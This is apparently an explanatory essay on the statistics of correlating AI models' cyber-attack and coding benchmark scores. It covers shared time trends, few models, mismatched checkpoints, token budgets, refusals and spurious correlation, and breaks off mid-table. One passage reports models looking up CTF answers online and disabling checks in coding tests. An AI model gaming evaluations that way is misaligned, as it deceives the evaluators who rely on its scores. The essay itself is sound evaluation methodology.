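# Correlating AI cyber and coding scores across model generations: shared time trends, few models, and floor and ceiling effects

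## What a correlation between cyber and coding scores is meant to show

AI developers and government testers give language models two kinds of tests that are relevant to computer security. In cyber tests a model tries to break into systems, and in coding tests it repairs or extends ordinary software. Scores on both have risen with nearly every generation of models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* documents this rise using results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since 2023. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time. Average success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025.

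A correlation coefficient summarizes a joint rise like this as a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the two scores move together perfectly. A high value can be read as evidence that hacking ability comes with programming ability, whether or not anyone wants it. If that is right, people could use a cheap public coding score to identify cyber risk before anyone runs a cyber test, and no developer could build a first-rate programmer without also building a capable hacker. But a high correlation can have other causes, some of which support neither conclusion.

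### The two kinds of test

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking exercise. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the model solves the task if it recovers the string. Cybench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), takes its 40 challenges from human CTF competitions. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes one in which the model had to analyse network traffic, extract malware from it, then decompile and decrypt the malware. Claude took 38 minutes, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that a skilled human would need at least an hour.

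In a software engineering benchmark, the model receives the source code of a real project and a description of a bug or a missing feature, and it must change the code so that it passes hidden checks. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which covers only Python. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor that covers four programming languages. In an invented example, a user reports that a calendar library crashes on 29 February. The model has to find the faulty function among thousands of files and correct the leap-year arithmetic. The hidden checks then test a range of dates, including dates that worked before, in case the fix broke something else.

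A model does better at both cyber and coding tasks if it can read unfamiliar code, run commands, notice that an approach has failed and try another. But a programmer wants software to work as its author intended, while a hacker usually wants it to do something else. That takes knowledge of subjects such as malware, encryption and memory layout, which fixing a leap-year bug doesn't require.

CTF tasks also cover only part of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even expert-level CTF tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes finding a vulnerability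 from writing an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploit writing. A cyber score therefore depends on the test used, and a different test may rank the same models differently.

### From paired scores to one number

To correlate the two kinds of score, an analyst pairs each model's coding score with its cyber score and plots the pair as a point on a chart, with coding on the horizontal axis and cyber on the vertical axis. Each new generation of models adds points. Models' scores on one test, in order of release, form a benchmark series, and the correlation describes how closely two such series rise and fall together.

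OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) has a small set of scores to practice on. OpenAI ran three of its models at the same effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks such as compiling code or setting up a server) and a set of CTF challenges.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CTF challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2 | 55.6% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT‑5.2‑Codex | 56.4% | 64.0% | 67.4% |
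| GPT‑5.3‑Codex | 56.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% |

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r. For each model, take the distance of its coding score from the average coding score and the distance of its cyber score from the average cyber score, and multiply the two. The product is positive when a model is above average on both tests or below average on both. Add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

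r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the coding and cyber scores of model i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, so an r of 0.9 corresponds to 81%. Because the formula multiplies each model's distances from the two averages, a single model far from the rest can dominate the result.

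The Spearman correlation, ρ, ignores distances and looks only at order. Rank the models on each test, then compute Pearson's r on the ranks. If no two models tie, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 1, 2, 5 and 60 on cyber. The order is the same on both tests, so ρ is exactly 1, while r is 0.81 because the points bend sharply upwards. It follows that whenever each new model beats the last on both tests, ρ will be 1 whatever the sizes of the gains.

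For OpenAI's three models, SWE-Bench Pro and the CTF challenges give r = 0.74 and ρ = 0.5. With Terminal-Bench as the coding test instead, r rises to 0.99 while ρ stays at 0.5. This is because GPT‑5.3‑Codex scores well above the other two models on both Terminal-Bench and the CTF challenges, and two points close together plus one far away nearly form a straight line. Three models are too few to support any conclusion about AI, but they do show how much a reported correlation can depend on one model and on the choice of test.

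### The by-product claim

The by-product claim is that improvements in general coding, reasoning and agentic ability raise cyber ability without cyber-specific training. Agentic ability means carrying out long, many-step tasks without help. The best-known statement of the claim is about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts.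 When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

The UK AI Security Institute took a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level CTF tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The institute saw this as a sign that Mythos was not an isolated case and that such skills are a by-product of broader gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a more conditional claim from the institute, that further increases could follow quickly if offensive skill is emerging as a by-product. The conditional wording seems right, because one would expect two developers to reach the same level at about the same time if the skill were a by-product, but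 also if both had been working on it.

Developers do work on cyber skills directly, at least some of the time, and even the companies that call those skills a by-product of general improvement do not say so about all their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) says that general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". Seven weeks later, OpenAI described GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the model that raised the correlation to 0.99 above, as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called Claude's CTF skills by-products of building a generally useful assistant, but explained in the same post that a small research team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

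Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is a cleaner case. In its launch text, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that full working exploits on a Firefox test rose from 22 in 250 trials for Opus 4.8 to 131 for Opus 5. If neither model was trained on cyber tasks, as Anthropic says, this comparison supports the by-product claim better than a correlation can. However, Anthropic says only that the skill "likely" reflects general gains, and a model that learns from large amounts of public code will have seen many security fixes even if no one set out to teach it hacking.

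### The case for testing cyber skills separately

Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, concedes much of the by-product claim but still tests for cyber skills. Its taxonomy of skills worth measuring, set out in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, deliberately excludes coding, planning and agentic reasoning. Irregular agrees that coding and cyber skills are probably highly correlated in AI systems, which would make coding tests quite helpful in judging cyber ability.

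Irregular's reasons for leaving coding out are mostly practical. If correlation were enough to include a skill, there would be no clear place to stop, and one could also test a model's English. Many cyber tasks already exercise coding. For example, a model given a long network capture, traffic logs and configuration files would benefit from writing a program to read them. Irregular also thinks the industry already gives coding plenty of attention.

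The taxonomy suggests a stronger reason, which is that much of it has no counterpart in a software engineering benchmark. One of its main headings is operational security, the skill of staying undetected during an attack and hard to identify afterwards. Another entry is social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. A tester could see a model fix every bug in SWE-bench Verified and still not know how good it is at either skill.

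Opus 5 shows the difficulty within a single model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it set new records on coding and knowledge-work evaluations but remained behind the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. The gap was almost entirely in exploitation. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 finished a working exploit in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. The coding scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap. However, the UK AI Security Institute ran an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 there, so how well coding scores predict cyber performance depends on the cyber test.

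### Three accounts of the same number

Suppose that the correlation across many models is 0.9. At least three accounts would lead one to expect it.

On the general-ability account, models differ mainly in one broad capability, g, which raises their scores on nearly everything. The coding and cyber scores each equal some multiple of g plus noise, and neither skill causes the other. On the transfer account, coding skill itself carries over to hacking, because understanding how programs work also means understanding how they fail. The cyber score then equals a multiple of the coding score plus noise. On the separate-training account, developers work on the two skills with different data and perhaps different teams, and both improve over time. Each score then equals some multiple of the release date plus noise.

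The equations for the general-ability and separate-training accounts are identical except that the date replaces g. If the noise is small, all three accounts yield a correlation close to 1. The coefficient also cannot show the direction of influence, because swapping x and y leaves r unchanged. Anthropic's by-product claim refers to "code, reasoning, and autonomy", so it covers both general ability and transfer, and only separate training contradicts it. The truth could easily be a mixture of the three, in different proportions for different developers.

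The accounts support different decisions. If general ability drives both scores, a coding score can warn of cyber risk, but a broad index of many benchmarks should do so at least as well, and a model that improves sharply at mathematics and reasoning should get a cyber evaluation even if its coding score has barely moved. In that case, a developer could not expect to hold back hacking skill simply by leaving security out of the training data, and would have to rely on safeguards and limits on access.

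If models gain cyber ability mainly through transfer from coding, a jump on a software engineering benchmark would be grounds for cyber testing before release, while a model specialised in, say, chemistry could reasonably get a lighter check. Any investment in automated programming would also advance automated hacking, which is a problem for companies whose main product is a coding assistant.

If developers trained hacking separately from coding, the coding score would be a much less reliable warning of cyber capability. It would still predict the cyber score while developers kept training the same way, because both scores would keep rising, but it would fail when a developer changed course, which is when a warning is most needed. A company that doubled its effort on exploit writing could produce a dangerous model with an unremarkable coding score, and one that dropped that effort could sell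 a model that codes very well but hacks poorly. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. To the extent that such efforts work, evaluators need to test hacking directly and ask developers what they trained for.

Three statistical problems can keep a correlation from helping us choose between these accounts. First, two scores that both rise with release date will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Second, few models have scores on both tests, and many of those models are closely related, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Third, a test so hard that most models score near zero, or so easy that most score near the maximum, hides the differences between models that the correlation is computed from.

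## Choosing the models and matching the scores

Before computing a correlation, an analyst has to decide what counts as one model and which of its published scores to pair. A careless choice can raise or lower the correlation even without shared time trends, a small number of models, or floor and ceiling effects.

### What counts as one model

Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may give different ones to testers and customers. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. One product name can therefore cover several systems with different scores.

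Claude Mythos Preview caused a public disagreement in this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested an early checkpoint, which finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer Mythos checkpoint, which the institute received later, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

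Commentators reached conflicting conclusions within days. On 13 May, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the institute had found the two models comparable. The institute published its newer results the same day, and Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos had outperformed GPT-5.5.

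Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to the two checkpoints, which it calls "early" and "April". Anthropic gave its partners the April version on 7 April. On Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines its collection of cyber benchmarks into one number, the early version scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with 3 months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months). The people who saw little difference may therefore have been right, because they were talking about the early version.

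If an analyst pairs Mythos Preview's coding score from the April version with its cyber score from the institute's first tests, the resulting data point doesn't describe any real system, and its score on "The Last Ones" is half what it should be. Entering both checkpoints as separate models would avoid that mistake, but they are so closely related that the second adds little information.

Smaller mismatches matter too, especially for the Spearman correlation. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level CTF tasks in the institute's first post, but in the later direct comparison it scored slightly below GPT-5.5's 71.4%. An analyst who combined the 73% from the first post with the 71.4% from the second would reverse the two models' ranks.

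The simplest rule is to enter each released model once, with the same checkpoint and reasoning setting on both tests. Even then, the recorded reasoning setting may not be the one the model used. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at three reasoning levels through several hosting companies. At one company, the setting never reached the model correctly, so it performed the same at all three levels.

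### Attempts and token budgets

Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. A pass@1 score is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over several runs. A pass@12 score is the share it solves at least once in 12 attempts. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI use pass@1, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports pass@12 on its CTF challenges and pass@16 on its simulated networks.

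If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task 10% of the time at pass@1 solves it 72% of the time at pass@12. An analyst can't use this formula to convert published averages without results for each task, because models with the same pass@1 average can have different pass@12 scores. For example, one model might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both score 50% at pass@1, but at pass@12 the first still scores 50% and the second scores almost 100%.

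Every model needs the same conditions on any one test, but the coding test and the cyber test can allow different numbers of attempts.

The same applies to the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce while attempting a task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured its effect in a study of cyber time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Lyptus, as quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), puts the 50% time horizon at 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Among models released since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months.

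Those figures assume two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. That is a factor of 3.4, or about ten months of progress at the recent doubling rate. Part of the gain may come from second attempts rather than the larger budget, because a third-party summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the second run as covering only the tasks that the model had failed.

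Peters did an earlier version of this study in June 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of the time. Three hours is about 30 times longer, but a year of progress at Lyptus's recent rate would multiply the horizon by only about 4, so much of the difference probably comes from changes in method. The first study gave models one attempt at each task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times. The planned extension included three to five runs per task, harder benchmarks and professional time estimates.

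Giving every model the same token budget makes scores comparable, but a low budget tends to hide some of the newest models' lead. AISI, which limits its own time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. Where testers publish results at several budgets, it is worth computing the correlation at each.

### Agent software

A language model needs agent software, called a scaffold, to run commands and edit files. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and passes back the results. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. By comparison, OpenAI's three models in the table above were only 1.2 points apart on SWE-Bench Pro.

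Agent software has improved, which raises both coding and cyber scores even when the model stays the same. If testers ran one unchanged model in three successive years, each time with the latest software, it might score 40, 50 and 60 on coding and 10, 20 and 30 on cyber. Pearson's r would be 1, although the model itself had not improved. In real data the models improve too, but if testers run each one with the software of its day, the correlation includes both kinds of progress.

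Epoch AI's *SWE-benchVerified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then re-evaluated key models, whose scores improved significantly. Its default chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. An analyst who used the old scores for old models and the new scores for new ones would add a jump to the coding series that came from the upgrade rather than the models.

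The same mistake is easy to make with cyber scores. A Princeton leaderboard for *Cybench* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a score of 17.5%. Peters cites a score of about 82% that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The two numbers don't belong in one series because Anthropic used its own setup and only a subset of the tasks, though much of the rise is surely real.

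The best remedy is to rerun the older models with current software. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, while measuring the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. For a correlation, comparability matters more. But a standard scaffold may suit some models better than others, and if both tests use it, those models will score higher on both. Repeating the analysis with a second scaffold would show how much this affects the correlation.

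Some mismatches are small enough to ignore. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI skips could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it changed GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1.

### Which models end up in the sample

The correlation can include a model only if both its cyber and coding scores are published, and developers choose which scores to publish. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Contamination is a good reason to change tests, but an analyst who relies on developers' published scores may then have one coding test for older models and another for newer ones.

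Cost also affects which models get tested. On the Princeton leaderboard, running GPT-4.5 on Cybench cost $265.89, against $0.48 for GPT-4o mini, and Peters left some models out of the first study because they were too expensive. Weak models are often missing from hard tests because testers expect them to fail. The UK institute's chart of beginner CTF tasks goes back to models from November 2022, while its chart of practitioner and expert tasks starts with models from August 2025.

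Correlating the scores of only the record-setting models can distort the result even more. Charts of AI progress often show just these models, the best at each date. Here are seven invented models in order of release.

| Model | Coding | Cyber | Record on both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 45 | 6 | No |
| C | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| D | 35 | 28 | No |
| E | 60 | 35 | Yes |
| F | 72 | 15 | No |
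| G | 75 | 50 | Yes |

Across all seven models, ρ is 0.57 and r is 0.55. If we keep only A, C, E and G, the four that set a record on both tests, r rises to 0.98 and ρ to exactly 1. The rank correlation ρ must be 1 because each of these models beat every earlier model on both tests. It would be 1 even if the scores were random numbers, as long as at least two models passed the filter. The filter removes the models that are evidence against a close link, such as F, which has a high coding score but a low cyber score.

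Selecting only the models that set cyber records is less extreme but still misleading. Their cyber scores then follow the order of release, so ρ measures only how consistently coding scores rose over time. AISI fits its time-horizon trend to the most capable models at each date, which is reasonable for estimating how fast the best models improve but would be a poor basis for a correlation.

Leaving out weak models usually has the opposite effect. If nobody had run A, B and D, the three models with the lowest coding scores, on the cyber test, ρ for the remaining four would be 0.4. When models are closer in ability, noise and each model's particular strengths account for more of the differences between their scores. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which models are missing, so an analyst should list them.

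### Scores that do not measure ability

A model may fail a cyber task because it refuses to attempt it. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, well below the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 at 75.48%. A separate entry labelled "Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP)" scored 74.58%. If that entry is the same model with fewer restrictions, refusals on about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise solve would explain the gap between the two Opus scores.

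GPT-6 Astra may be a similar case. It scored 41.07%, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored above 76%. Its average test lasted about 4 minutes, compared with 12 and 16 minutes for the other two. Early refusals would fit these results, but the scores and times alone can't prove that the model refused.

Ordinary coding tasks give a model much less reason to refuse, so refusals mainly lower the cyber score. If the strongest models have the strictest safeguards, this can make the correlation look weak even when the underlying abilities are closely linked. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone deciding which product to buy, but a version without the safeguards is better for studying ability. Dropping the refused tasks is risky because they may be harder than the rest. Some of Vals AI's results also include responses from a fallback model, so part of the score belongs to a model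 other than the one under test.

In 56 of CyberBench's 116 tasks, the model receives a known bug and must change the source code so that the crash disappears and the program still behaves correctly. These tasks are very close to a software engineering benchmark, so correlating the overall score with SWE-bench Verified would partly correlate coding with coding. An analyst should use the bug-finding results separately.

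Cheating can distort both cyber and coding scores. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models looking up CTF answers online and disabling checks in coding tests.

### The columns of a usable table

The easiest approach is to start with one row for each model on each test, and to pair a coding row with a cyber row only when the model, checkpoint and reasoning setting match. If a tester hasn't published a condition, the analyst should enter "unknown". The analyst can then compute the correlation on all the pairs and again on only those with fully matched conditions.

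| Column | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The exact version, and whether customers received it |
| Developer and model family | Enough to identify closely related models |
| Release date | The date of this version |
| Reasoning setting | The level used in the test |
| Test and version | Also the number of tasks run and any left out |
| Score | The percentage, with results for each task if available |
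| Attempts | pass@1, pass@12 or another rule, and the number of runs |
| Token budget | The limit per task, and whether it includes text reread from memory |
| Agent software | Name and version |
| Tester and test date | Who ran the test, and when |
| Refusals and fallbacks | How many there were, and how the tester scored them |
| Reason for a missing score | Not run, not published, or test discontinued |

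## Measuring and removing the shared rise over time

An analyst who has release dates can easily calculate how much correlation the shared rise in scores produces by itself. Removing that rise is harder because each method relies on an assumption about the shape of AI progress, and a wrong assumption can itself create a correlation.

### Why unrelated series correlate

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless and would disappear in a much longer record.

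The test goes wrong because it assumes that the observations are independent, but each year's death rate is usually close to the previous year's. Forty-six values that drift slowly downwards therefore contain much less information than 46 independent ones.

To see how much this matters, Yule built unrelated artificial series and correlated them ten observations at a time. Some were independent random numbers. Others were random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Yule made these by drawing numbered discs from a bag and keeping a running total. In a third kind, each step resembled the steps just before it, so a series that had begun to rise usually kept rising.

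| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers | 4 of 600 | 0.7% |
| Random walks | 71 of 600 | 12% |
| Steps that resemble the previous steps | 349 of 600 | 58% |

Ten observations is about the number of models in a typical comparison of cyber and coding scores. Benchmark series probably look most like the bottom row, because they have risen with nearly every generation. In Yule's experiment, high correlations were positive about as often as negative, because an artificial series was as likely to fall as to rise. AI scores on both kinds of test have risen, so their correlation is nearly always positive.

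Economists had the same problem. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and tested every pair for a relationship at the 5% level. A sound test would have found a relationship in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but this one found a relationship in 76. When they tested the changes from one value to the next instead of the values themselves, the number fell to 8.

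They also gave a real example, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and another spending measure for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R², the share of variation a regression accounts for after a penalty for extra variables, was 0.99. For yearly changes it was −0.03, so the regression accounted for essentially none of the variation.

Giles (2015) explains in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* that a longer record makes the problem of shared time trends worse, because the usual test statistic keeps growing as the series get longer. Adding another two years of model releases could therefore make a meaningless correlation look more convincing. Adding more models from the same months instead lets the analyst compare models with nearly the same release date.

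Replacing Pearson's r with a more flexible measure also doesn't help. Two series that rise at every release have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1. Distance correlation is designed to detect relationships of any shape, but *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) cites simulations in which 1,000 pairs of independent random walks produced substantial distance correlations.

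### Steady trends, random walks and cointegration

A rising benchmark series could come from either of two processes, and the right way to remove the rise depends on which it is. With a steady trend, scores follow a fixed line and each model lands somewhat above or below it:

xₜ = a + bt + eₜ

Here t is the position in the release order, b is the average gain per release and eₜ is a random departure from the line. With a random walk that drifts upwards, each model starts from where the last one finished:

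xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

Suppose that scores rise by 8 points per release on average, and one model scores 6 points higher than expected. If scores follow a steady trend, the extra 6 points are a one-off, so we should expect the next model to return to the trend line and score only 2 points higher than this one. If scores follow a random walk, the extra 6 points are permanent, and we should expect the next model to gain the full 8.

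The rise in AI scores is probably a mixture of a steady trend and a random walk. Steady growth in training compute would tend to produce a steady trend. But developers also reuse data, code and training methods, so a breakthrough in one model usually carries over to its successors, as in a random walk.

A good straight-line fit doesn't prove that scores have a trend over time. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that regressing a random walk with no trend on time gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the series is. The standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one.

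If both series are random walks, they could still have a lasting connection. Two random walks are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them, such as y − 1.2x, keeps returning to the same level. For example, the prices of one company's shares on two stock exchanges both wander, but traders soon close any gap between them. Cointegrated cyber and coding scores would be better evidence of a link than a high correlation, because unrelated random walks eventually drift apart.

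To test for cointegration, an analyst fits a line that predicts cyber scores from coding scores and checks whether the residuals keep returning to zero or drift away. About ten models are far too few for this. Suppose the scores are cointegrated and each release retains 80% of the previous residual. The analyst then has to distinguish 80% from the 100% of a random walk. With ten observations, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √[(1 − 0.8²)/10], or 19 percentage points, which is about as large as the difference itself. Fitting the line also makes the residuals look more stable than they should, because it chooses the line that makes them smallest.

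If both series follow steady trends instead, the test has little meaning, because some combination of two straight lines always cancels the rise in both, whether or not the skills are connected.

### How closely scores follow release date

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the rise in scores over time on several tests. They gave leading models budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt on CTF tasks and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, then compared each model's score at the largest budget with its release date.

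The researchers used Kendall's correlation, τ, which compares the models two at a time. τ is the difference between the number of pairs in which the newer model scores higher and the number in which it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. They also estimated the rise, from the oldest model to the newest, in the share of tasks that a model could solve in at least two of its attempts.

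| Test | Models | Kendall correlation with release date | Rise in share of tasks solved at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTF tasks | 10 | 0.944 | 49 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 | 0.867 | 25 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | 0.414 | 4 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 6 | 0.067 | 10 points |

Ten models make 45 pairs, and τ is 0.944 when one pair is tied, one is out of order and the rest are in order. The CTF scores therefore ranked the models almost exactly by age. On SWE-Bench Pro, a τ of 0.414 corresponds to ten pairs in order, four out of order and one tied.

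Terminal-Bench also tests software work, and its scores followed date closely, so it would be a mistake to conclude that software engineering ability has little to do with date. The SWE-Bench Pro scores improved so little over the period that small random differences could easily have changed the order. The samples also differ, since only four models took both the CTF tasks and SWE-Bench Pro.

A much larger sample shows a somewhat weaker relationship. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability score per model. Across 757 models, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.880 with release date. Zhu had planned the correlation as a check on the scale's validity, but considered it weak evidence because almost any competent measure of capability would pass.

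If nearly every reasonable test correlates with date at about 0.88, then nearly every pair of them will correlate well, which makes a correlation between two benchmarks hard to interpret. Zhu's sample includes many models that were never among the best of their time, which weakens the correlation with date. Cyber tests are usually run on leading models, whose scores are likely to follow date more closely.

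### The correlation that date produces by itself

Suppose that date is the only connection between a coding score x and a cyber score y. Put x, y and the date t on scales with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score then splits into a part that date predicts and a residual:

x = r(x,t)·t + u
y = r(y,t)·t + v

Fitting the lines by least squares guarantees that the residuals u and v are uncorrelated with t. If date is the only link, they are also uncorrelated with each other. On these scales the correlation between x and y is simply the average of x times y. Multiplying out gives four terms, and three of them average zero. The remaining term contains t², which averages 1, so

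r(x,y) = r(x,t) · r(y,t)

If two scores each correlate with date at 0.9 and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.81. Two scales that follow date as closely as Zhu's would correlate at about 0.77.

The partial correlation measures what remains after date is held constant:

r(x,y | t) = [r(x,y) − r(x,t)·r(y,t)] / √[(1 − r(x,t)²)(1 − r(y,t)²)]

The numerator subtracts the correlation that date produces. The denominator rescales the remainder, because a score that follows date closely has little variation left. The result equals the correlation between the residuals u and v.

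When both scores have a correlation of 0.9 with date, the denominator is 0.19. An observed correlation of 0.85 between the scores then gives a partial correlation of (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or 0.21, while an observed 0.95 gives 0.74. The two observed correlations are close, but the first suggests a weak link beyond date and the second a strong one. The lowest possible observed correlation in this case is 0.62, which occurs when the residuals move in exactly opposite directions. An observed correlation of 0.7 may look like a fairly strong positive link, but it gives a partial correlation of −0.58.

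The partial correlation is also sensitive to each score's correlation with date. If the observed correlation between the two scores is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.02 when both date correlations are 0.92 rather than 0.9, and 0.34 when both are 0.88. A handful of models is too few to estimate a date correlation that precisely.

Kendall correlations can't be used directly in these formulas, but for normally distributed data they can be converted with r = sin(πτ/2). After this rough conversion, McFadyen and colleagues' correlations with date become 0.996 for CTF tasks, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.61 for SWE-Bench Pro. Date alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.97 between CTF scores and Terminal-Bench, but only 0.60 between CTF scores and SWE-Bench Pro. When cyber scores follow date almost perfectly, their correlation with any other test is close to that test's own correlation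 with date.

Date can only stand in for other things that change along with it, which is why Yule objected to treating time as a cause. For AI models, these include more training compute, better data and methods, and perhaps deliberate security training. If the by-product claim is right, some of these raise coding and cyber ability together, so subtracting the effect of date also removes part of the effect that the claim describes.

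In the extreme case, general ability rises by exactly the same amount with each release and determines both scores, apart from random noise. The by-product claim would then be true, but the partial correlation would be about zero, because removing date would also remove general ability and leave only noise. A partial correlation therefore tests only whether models that score above the trend for their release date in coding also do so in hacking. A clearly positive result would support a link beyond date, but a result near zero wouldn't refute the by-product claim.

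### An example in which the sign reverses

Here are eight invented models, released at equal intervals. Each residual is the difference between a model's score and the straight-line trend for that type of score, which rises 8.4 points per release for coding and 10.6 for cyber.

| Release | Coding | Cyber | Coding residual | Cyber residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | −2.1 | +5.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | +1.5 | −2.4 |
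| 3 | 38 | 20 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | +2.7 | −6.6 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 | −0.7 | +2.8 |
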